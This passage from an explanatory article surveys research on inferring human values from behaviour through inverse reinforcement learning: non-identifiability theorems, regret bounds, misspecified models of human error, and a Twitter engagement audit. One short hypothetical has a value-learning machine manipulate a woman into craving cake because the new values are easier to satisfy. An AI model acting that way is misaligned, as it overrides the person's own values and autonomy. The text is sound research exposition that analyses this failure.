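The machine cannot calculate this without $P(p)$, the probability it assigns to each planner in advance. Suppose it starts with two equally likely reward functions, one that ranks cake above salad and one that ranks salad above cake. It also considers two planners, and assigns 90% to the one that picks the better option and 10% to the one that picks the worse. The woman orders cake. Either she prefers cake and chose well, which had a probability of 45%, or she prefers salad and chose badly, which had 5%. The machine now assigns a 90% probability to her preferring cake, a figure that comes from the designer's assumption about planners. Another thousand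 cake orders would not change it, because both explanations predict every one of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. In this case, the woman's orders are the "is", and her reward function serves as the "ought" because it determines which of her orders were mistakes. The comparison is a little loose because what she values may itself be a fact about her, and the theorem shows only that her policy does not determine that fact.

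In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah considers whether a machine could get around this problem by learning a person's biases and values at the same time, and sums up the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

### How much a machine could lose

The next result concerns *regret*, which is how much value is lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Writing $V^*_R(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

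$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the machine's own policy. Since every reward function is compatible with what the person does, the machine cannot exclude any of them. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

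Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for machines that receive an unreliable reward signal. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap between the best achievable value, $M$, and the worst, $m$. A policy that earns $v$ under $R$ has regret $M - v$. Under $-R$, the best achievable value is $-m$ and the same policy earns $-v$, so its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

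Suppose the right meal in the café is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A machine that always serves cake loses 2 if the woman's values favour salad. A machine that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever meal her values favour. By the bound, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss than the coin toss, even if the machine has watched the woman all her life.

The proof gives a worst-case bound, in which absurd reward functions count as much as sensible ones. Everitt and colleagues call their version unsurprising, and Armstrong and Mindermann say much the same of theirs. If the planner could be anything, behaviour has no connection to values, so nobody should expect to learn values from behaviour.

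Some assumption is clearly necessary, but a plausible one may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also studied environments in which the reward signal is wrong in at most two states. They showed that a Bayesian machine trying to maximise the true reward could do almost as badly as possible, because it had no way to find out which states those were. If the signal might be wrong in any of 100 states, the machine's average loss could approach 0.99 per step, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward. They proved this only for reward signals, not for planners, but it suggests that knowing a person rarely errs is of limited use without knowing when those errors occur.

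### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could distinguish the two, so the reason to reject the angel theory is that it is needlessly complicated. Believing it would do little harm, though, because its predictions are just as good.

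Two decompositions of the same policy also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on the reward function will behave differently depending on which decomposition it picks. A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that a man who drinks coffee every morning may wish he could do without it. He has also never tried heroin, and if he did he would probably want more. Everything he has done fits both the view that drinking coffee is a mistake and the view that avoiding heroin is, so a machine could help him to give up coffee or to start taking heroin.

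To test whether simplicity could settle such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. They then show how to build three *degenerate* decompositions from any policy $\pi$:

- The *indifferent* planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.
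- The *anti-greedy* planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function, $-R_\pi$, gives −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these pairs reproduces the woman's behaviour perfectly but explains none of it. They are also nearly as simple as any decomposition can be. Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a few added instructions turn a program for any decomposition into a program for the policy. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than a million bits. A few added instructions also turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If each of these conversions takes at most a hundred bits, the degenerate pairs are within about two hundred bits of the simplest decomposition.

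Every decomposition also has an opposite. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$. If the correct account of the woman is that she pursues health and pleasure fairly well, with lapses, the opposite account is that she pursues illness and misery and nearly always fails. The two accounts differ in length by only a few bits.

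For example, suppose the woman orders cake at one lunch, although salad would have been better by her own standards.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: orders cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Tempted: takes the higher reward, except that she can't resist cake on the counter | 0 | 1 | Salad |

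All four decompositions predict cake. The last is the one most people would find reasonable. The anti-greedy pair also leads the machine to serve salad, but only because this lunch was a lapse. It gives −1 to everything else she does too, so the same machine would try to keep her away from her friends, her job and her dentist. The machine would serve cake under a fifth decomposition, which reverses the reasonable pair: salad is worth −1, cake is worth 0, and the woman seeks the lower reward except when there is cake on the counter.

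Other measures of simplicity do not obviously work better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. This penalises the greedy pair, because the planner has to compute the person's choice again for each action it considers. The penalty disappears if planners can read the reward function's source code, since the planner can then detect the repetition and compute the choice only once. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty because it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the halves to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others.

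### The step that rests on a conjecture

Everything up to this point has been proved, at least for programming languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. The proofs show that bad decompositions are close to the simplest one. They don't show whether the reasonable decomposition is just as close, or is itself the simplest. This matters because the usual way of favouring simple hypotheses halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length. If the reasonable decomposition were 20 bits shorter than every rival, the machine would favour it by about a million to one.

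Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is far from the minimum. They do not prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They offer three qualitative reasons instead.

One reason is that human error is complicated. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because they treat either all of a person's actions as errors or none of them. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the woman's policy already includes what she would pay for chocolate after reading out her social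 security number, so any program for the policy has to reproduce the effect. Even a very long description of her values and biases could be the shortest such program.

A better reason is that people's judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable decomposition of the woman's policy would therefore contain information about whoever judged it reasonable, and a program that only has to reproduce her behaviour doesn't need that information. This applies mostly where people disagree. Almost everyone would agree that she is making a mistake if she orders carrot cake because she thinks it is low in calories.

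Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this is not proof, and it is fairly weak evidence, since even a simple rule can be hard to find.

The conjecture seems likely to be true, but the case against relying on simplicity does not depend on it entirely. An instruction to minimise is about as long as an instruction to maximise, so the reasonable decomposition and its opposite probably differ by only a few bits. Even a three-bit difference in favour of the reasonable one would make the odds only eight to one, which is not much protection against a machine that pursues the exact opposite of what someone values.

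Reviewers of the draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had already questioned this step. One objected that the draft simply assumed that the reasonable decomposition was complex, and that its theorems involved a constant with no stated upper limit. If that constant were large, the degenerate pairs would be "among the simplest" only in the sense that they belonged to an enormous set. The reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture. The same reviewer thought that the regret bound added little to earlier work by Everitt and his colleagues, and advised giving more space to the new result about simplicity.

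Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any human data. The theorems don't need data, but the complaint is a fair criticism of the conjecture, which is about how complex real people are. The reviewer added that existing IRL methods work well enough in practice even though their reward functions are ambiguous. That is true for the narrow tasks researchers mostly use them for.

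### What the proof leaves open

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and there is no accepted account of which languages are reasonable. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct decomposition of the woman's policy and every other decomposition needs an extremely long program. The simplest answer would then be the right one, but only someone who already knew the answer could have designed the language. A less contrived language might include ready-made concepts such as temptation and honest mistake. This could well make the reasonable decomposition shorter by building in human judgements about error.

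A more important limitation is that the theorems are about policies, and a policy leaves out how the brain produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the players compare cards and the better hand takes the money. Two different computations could have led her to call. If she wants to win, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she thinks she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she estimates her chances from his confidence and calls because she thinks she will probably lose.

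Anyone who could read Alice's program would know which decomposition was correct, provided that its variable names meant what they appeared to mean. The theorems therefore do not rule out that studying the brain could distinguish between decompositions that behaviour cannot. But neurons have no names, so somebody would have to establish which neural processes amount to wanting something and which amount to making a mistake.

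Not every degenerate decomposition is dangerous, either. Under the greedy pair, the machine scores highest by doing what the woman does, so it imitates her. Under the indifferent pair, every action scores the same. A machine might instead average over decompositions, giving simpler ones more weight. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs assign opposite scores to every action, so they cancel out if their weights are equal. If the anti-greedy pair takes even one more bit to describe, the greedy pair has twice its weight, and the average favours imitation. Assuming the reasonable decomposition is too complex to have much influence, a machine that relied on simplicity would probably end up copying people, which would be a failure of ambitious value learning but not a catastrophe.

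A machine that can influence people is more worrying. A person's policy covers every situation, so it includes what they do after manipulative advertising, drugs or coercion. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override someone's behaviour in this way. If it makes the woman crave cake and eat it happily for the rest of her life, she may have acquired new values that she is pursuing well, or she may still have her old ones but be unable to act on them.

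The machine assigns the first explanation a probability of 1%. If it leaves her alone, she will get 10 units of value on either explanation. If it makes her crave cake, she will get 100 units by the new values, because cake is easy to supply, and 9.5 by the old ones. The expected value of interfering is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4$, which is more than 10, so the machine interferes. The machine can therefore act on a wrong decomposition even when it assigns it a small probability, if the wrong values are much easier to satisfy.

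Later research on IRL has mostly accepted that something besides behaviour has to narrow down the possible reward functions. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from other data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit, $\epsilon$, on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps every reward function that respects these limits. The paper proves that under certain conditions this recovers the rewards consistent with an ideal demonstrator whom the machine never observes. But the method cannot get $\epsilon$ from the demonstrations, because the same behaviour is flawless under one reward function and terrible under another. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some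 of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

### When the goal is known

A more recent theorem reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about a different problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They assume most of what Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. The observer knows the system's goal, and the system always chooses the action it expects to achieve that goal best. The system also correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. The observer doesn't know the system's *world model*, its internal picture of what causes what.

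In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two world models match all the observations so far. In the first, A works for 20% of these new patients and B for 80%. In the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, but its past behaviour is the same either way.

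They then calculate that the AI's preference for the second treatment, measured as a difference in success rates, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the observations narrow it, but not enough to rule out either choice. Observations from more environments narrow the range further, and sometimes allow the observer to rule out a choice. But if the observer knows only that the new environment is different, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out anything.

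So the uncertainty Bellot and colleagues describe is closer to the experimental kind. It comes from gaps in what the observer has seen, and suitable observations can reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine has no such gaps. Real value learning would face both problems, because nobody can watch a person in every situation and because people's beliefs about causes are part of their planners. The woman who thinks carrot cake is light has a wrong world model, but a machine that has only seen her in one café may be unable to tell.

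Bellot and colleagues also consider an observer who does not know the AI's goal. For example, the medical AI may have learned to pursue a notion of health that differs from the one its designers measure. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two notions are related, they can infer nothing about what the AI will do in the new environment. If they assume that at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the designers' measure are also healthy by the AI's, they can infer that the AI's preference for the second treatment lies between −0.64 and 0.82. The 90% figure is an assumption about what the AI values, which the observer must supply separately from the data.

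## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

A machine that learns values from behaviour needs a model of human error, and no such model will be completely right. A machine's model is *misspecified* when the process that actually produces someone's behaviour is not among those the machine considers. If small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred values, researchers could make machines steadily safer by improving their models. But if small errors could lead to very wrong values, a nearly correct model might be no safer than a crude one.

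### A paper due in nine days

Steinhardt and Evans give an example on the AI Alignment Forum in which a wrong model does a lot of damage. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth, and a machine has to infer from this how much the reward is worth to her.

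A perfectly rational person would not do this. She would write the paper on the first day if it was worth the effort, and otherwise never write it. But people often put off things they care about. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of something falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. A simple version divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives.

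Suppose that Alice discounts in this way, that the finished paper is worth 5 to her, and that the reward arrives three days after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth

$$-1 + \frac{5}{1+3} = 0.25$$

and planning to work tomorrow is worth

$$-\frac{1}{1+1} + \frac{5}{1+4} = 0.5$$

Putting the work off for a day halves the weight of the effort but only reduces the reward from 1.25 to 1, so she decides to start tomorrow. The next morning the numbers are the same, and she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone it again. Working is still worth 0.25 and giving up is worth nothing, so she writes the paper.

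Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on nine days of this behaviour with two models. The first assumed, as IRL usually does, that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, meaning that the reward was worth less to her than the effort it took. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of the reward went back to about where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The second model allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

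So the usual assumption misled the machine rather than just leaving it uncertain. An assistant that trusted this assumption on the sixth evening might fill the rest of Alice's week with other jobs, when she needed an earlier deadline. More days of watching would not have helped either. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the two models would be wider if she had longer to finish.

### Other ways to misread a person

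A machine can also be wrong about what people know and what they can do. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. If the machine wrongly assumes that people have an option, it will infer that they are choosing to avoid it. For example, a man in a wheelchair may never take the train because his station has no lift, but the machine will infer that he dislikes trains.

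*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) examines records that leave out things the decision-maker could see. A doctor in intensive care might change a treatment because of how a patient looks, and a machine that has only the charts would then try to explain the change by her values. Benac and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates how much information could be missing, and tested it on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and real intensive-care data.

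People also get better at things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to allow for human error assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time. A machine that assumes this about a beginner at chess will treat her early blunders and later good moves as equally reliable evidence of what she is trying to do.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull revision to pass an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys dull work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal of passing the exam could be right every day, but small errors in how it represents her plan could bring it below 99%. If we then chose the more accurate model, we would choose the one that is wrong about what she wants, and it would predict that she will go on revising even if she finds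 a much quicker way to pass.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that looking more closely at the student's behaviour would favour the right model, because the way she revises would show that she has an exam in mind. They think this is reasonable but not certain. In language modelling, researchers expected models based on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that treated it as a simple sequence of words, but the simpler models did better.

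A bad fit can sometimes warn researchers that their model is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then searched for the rewards, noise levels and discount rate that best explained them. The researchers had chosen a road layout in which no combination of these captured the driver's behaviour. In Alice's case the warning would be easy to miss, because the noise setting accounted for the mismatch.

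### Which wrong models are harmless

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead a machine, but not which wrong models do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three planners that IRL researchers most often assume. Suppose a person has the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$, while the machine assumes a different planner, $\hat{p}$, and has unlimited data. It ends up with a reward function $\hat{R}$ that would produce the same policy under its own assumption:

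$$\hat{p}(\hat{R}) = p(R)$$

Skalse and Abate asked how far $\hat{R}$ could be from $R$, using two standards. The weaker standard requires both reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters whenever the machine cannot achieve the best policy.

| Planner the machine assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
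|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any true planner that gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely | A wrong value of $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy: trades reward against keeping behaviour random | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving than the assumption of perfect rationality. Suppose a woman picks the better of two options 90% of the time, whatever the stakes. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ will infer a difference in value of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for every choice she makes. It will correctly learn that she prefers Earl Grey to Darjeeling and that she would rather carry her allergy medicine than leave it at home, but it will give these preferences equal weight. This does no harm as long as the machine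 can provide both. If her bag has room for only the tea or the medicine, the machine will be indifferent between them.

A wrong $\beta$ is less harmful. If the machine assumes $\beta$ is 1 when it is really 3, it infers differences in value that are three times too large, which amounts to a change of units. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the same mistake as a rescaled reward and derives an upper limit on how far the expert's behaviour falls short by the machine's standard. The limit grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 10% error in $\beta$ is a hundredth of the limit for a 100% error.

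The important restriction is that the best action must be the most likely one. This excludes people who give in to temptation more often than not, and Alice on each of her first eight days.

### How far off the inferred values can be

None of the three standard planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions affect the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate assumed that a very small error in either would still lead to a similar reward function, but they showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not always true.

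They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the machine uses even a slightly wrong discount factor, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. The proof covers all three standard planners and any environment in which actions affect what happens next.

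This is because strong feelings can cancel out in a person's behaviour, as they did for the woman who loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it. Suppose Ana and Ben can each spend a year working abroad, and both have a discount factor of 0.9 per year. The work is worth 1 to each of them, valued at the time of arrival. Ana is indifferent to arriving and leaving. Ben loves arriving, which he values at 90, and hates leaving a year later, which he values at −100. Discounted to the time of arrival, these feelings add up to $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so he behaves exactly as Ana does.

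Suppose the machine uses a discount factor of 0.92, perhaps because its designers regard the extra impatience as a mistake. By that standard, the year is still worth 1 to Ana, but to Ben it is worth $1 + 90 - 92 = -1$. The machine cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, so it will give one of them bad advice. If Ben's feelings were ten times as strong, the year would be worth $1 + 900 - 920 = -19$ to him. However close the two discount factors are, strong enough feelings about coming and going can still make the year's value to Ben negative.

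Mistakes about probabilities have a similar effect. A bet with equal chances of winning or losing 1,000 has an expected value of zero, so someone who cares strongly about both outcomes might act as though they cared about neither. If the machine estimates their chance of winning at 51%, it will value the same bet at 20.

Nobody observes a policy exactly, so the machine's estimate of what a person does will always be slightly off. Skalse and Abate also prove in their later paper that, for the Boltzmann and causal-entropy planners, even a tiny error in this estimate can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who very slightly prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee, yet their rankings are opposite. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how much is at stake, so reversing such a preference counts as the largest possible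 error even if the person would hardly notice.

The results about discounting are harder to dismiss, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely and any machine's estimate will be at least slightly wrong. The same paper concludes that guaranteeing accurate inferences in the real world may be prohibitively difficult. But its theorems describe the worst case, for which one pair of people like Ana and Ben is enough, and they don't show how common such pairs are. Few people have enormous feelings about arriving and leaving that cancel out almost perfectly. If a machine could rule out reward functions like Ben's without also ruling out the true one, some of the negative results might disappear.

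### When a better model gives better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, such as how hard a driver presses a pedal, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person whose values the machine gets badly wrong. This person's policy is arbitrarily close to the machine's model, and the observed actions are the most likely under it. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters, the numbers that define the reward function, is more than half the largest possible.

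The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. It is as if a driver were especially drawn to pressing the pedal down by 31.7%, but not by 31.6% or 31.8%, and 31.7% happened to be the value in the data. Hong and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to be like this, and look for conditions that exclude such cases.

Their main condition is that both the person's policy and the machine's model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that raising the value of an option never makes a person turn away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will not make them switch to vanilla. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde{\theta}$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ for the machine's model of it. Under this condition,

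$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and is zero when they agree. Here it is averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward parameters. If researchers halve this average error in their model of people, they halve the upper limit on the expected squared error in the inferred reward.

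Hong and colleagues apply this to a person who is more short-sighted than the machine assumes. If the machine uses the discount factor $\tilde{\gamma}$ and the person's is $\gamma^*$, the error in the model is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde{\gamma}-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A small mistake about discounting should therefore lead to a small error in the reward, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The difference lies in an assumption that Hong and colleagues make at the start, that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the person's behaviour best. This excludes Ana and Ben, who have different values and behave identically. Both results can be true, and which one applies depends on how much the machine already knows about the form that people's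 values take.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the limit is 100. On the same scale, a model in which the person acts completely at random could be wrong by at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.6.

In experiments, however, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the human led to only small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, the machine had to infer how much a goal was worth to a simulated person, who was either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would succeed. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad, sometimes from a simulated pilot who was still learning.

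They also collected landings from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A machine that assumed they were expert pilots could easily infer that they were aiming for where they crashed. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the machine a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play. The machine located the pad more accurately as the mixture became more like the real players.

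This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The machine only had to find a single number, and each new model was a step straight towards the correct one. The researchers could also measure progress because they knew where the pad was. A psychologist refining a model of temptation or procrastination can't check in this way whether the inferred values are getting closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that someone who relied on the guarantee there could get disastrous results without knowing it.

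### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Human error can even help a machine infer preferences if the machine models the error correctly. Suppose it correctly models Alice as discounting hyperbolically and believing her plans to start tomorrow. With the same cost and delay as before, and a reward of $R$, working today is worth $R/4 - 1$ and planning to work tomorrow is worth $R/5 - 1/2$. She starts at once only if $R$ is above 10. On the last day she works only if $R$ is above 4. If she finishes at the deadline, the machine can therefore infer that the paper is worth between 4 and 10 to her. A rational person who did not discount the future would write it on the first day whether it were worth 2 or 200, so the machine would learn only that it was worth more than the effort.

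Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect in simulations. They generated 20 small random environments and simulated people with various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness, an illusion of control and sensitivity to losses. The machine knew each person's bias exactly and had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. Every type of bias except one, at some strength, made the simulated person reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational person would. The exception was based on prospect theory, in which people feel losses and gains unequally.

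A driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences gave a similar result. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they preferred, and the machine typically gave the correct set a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the machine then typically gave the correct set a probability of about 50%.

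The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues simulated biased people and had the machine assume Boltzmann rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the distant reward is not much better.

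A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, the machine did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it modelled the right type of bias at the wrong strength. It even did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming that people discounted the future steeply when they were planning only a few steps ahead. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that an imperfect model of human psychology is worth having, although gaining an advantage from someone's bias still requires a precise model of it.

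Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function. Asking volunteers to report their values would have required a theory of which reports to believe. So their results show how much a machine gains from the right error model when the researchers have built that model into the simulation, but not how to tell which error model is right for a real person.

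### What Twitter users clicked and what they said they wanted

Social media companies have long used behaviour as evidence of what people want, on a far larger scale than any experiment in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, repost or linger for at least two minutes. Such a ranking treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see a post, so it makes very little allowance for user error. It is not IRL, however, and a company that earns money from attention has its own reasons for maximising engagement.

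*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts. Some people may want emotional posts, so this alone does not show that the algorithm was wrong about users' preferences, and researchers had to ask users what they wanted.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen to hide them at first. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They then showed both sets in random order and asked about each post, including whether the person wanted to be shown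 posts like it. They had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

The posts that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Milli and colleagues found that reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Judged by their behaviour, people preferred the engagement ranking, but when Milli and colleagues asked, people did not prefer the political posts it had selected.

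This is a real case of the problem in the café. A machine that saw only the engagement could conclude that people want angrier political posts, though the same people say they don't. But the audit does not prove that the engagement misrepresents what people want. Survey answers can reflect what people think a researcher wants to hear, and economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. If someone reads furious political posts every evening but tells a survey that they would rather not, they may be reading on impulse, or their answer may describe the person they would like to be. The finding also covers only political posts, so it does not show that users disliked the ranking as a whole.

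Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the collected posts by how much each user said they valued them. The resulting timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. They may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's existing views, so relying on what people say could introduce its own bias. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings but give engagement much more weight. People answer surveys far less often than they click on posts, which makes their stated preferences harder to predict.

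## Where a model of human error could come from

People routinely infer one another's goals. If a customer at the till pats his pockets and looks alarmed, the cashier concludes that he has lost his wallet, not that he wants to pat his pockets. This ability is the best reply to the critics, because if people can do this, usable assumptions about human error must exist, and the remaining task is to give them to a machine.

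People begin to infer goals from behaviour in infancy. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports that six-month-olds treat simple human movements as aimed at a goal. Infants between six and twelve months do the same with shapes moving on a screen, and expect a shape to take the most efficient route to its goal even after the obstacles change. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds offered to help adults they had watched fail at something. To help, a child has to infer a goal that the adult did not achieve.

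Baker and colleagues think that people infer each other's goals by *inverse planning*. An observer has a rough idea of how someone with a given goal would act, and works backwards from the actions to the goal. They add that many goals could explain the same actions, so the observer also needs strong prior knowledge of what people tend to want.

That is consistent with the theorem about decompositions, which applies to human observers as well as machines, and it is why Armstrong and Mindermann think that people share *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both that favour some decompositions over others and cannot be learned from observation. For example, "people rarely want to be ill" is an assumption about rewards, and "someone who forgets her umbrella has made a mistake" is an assumption about planners.

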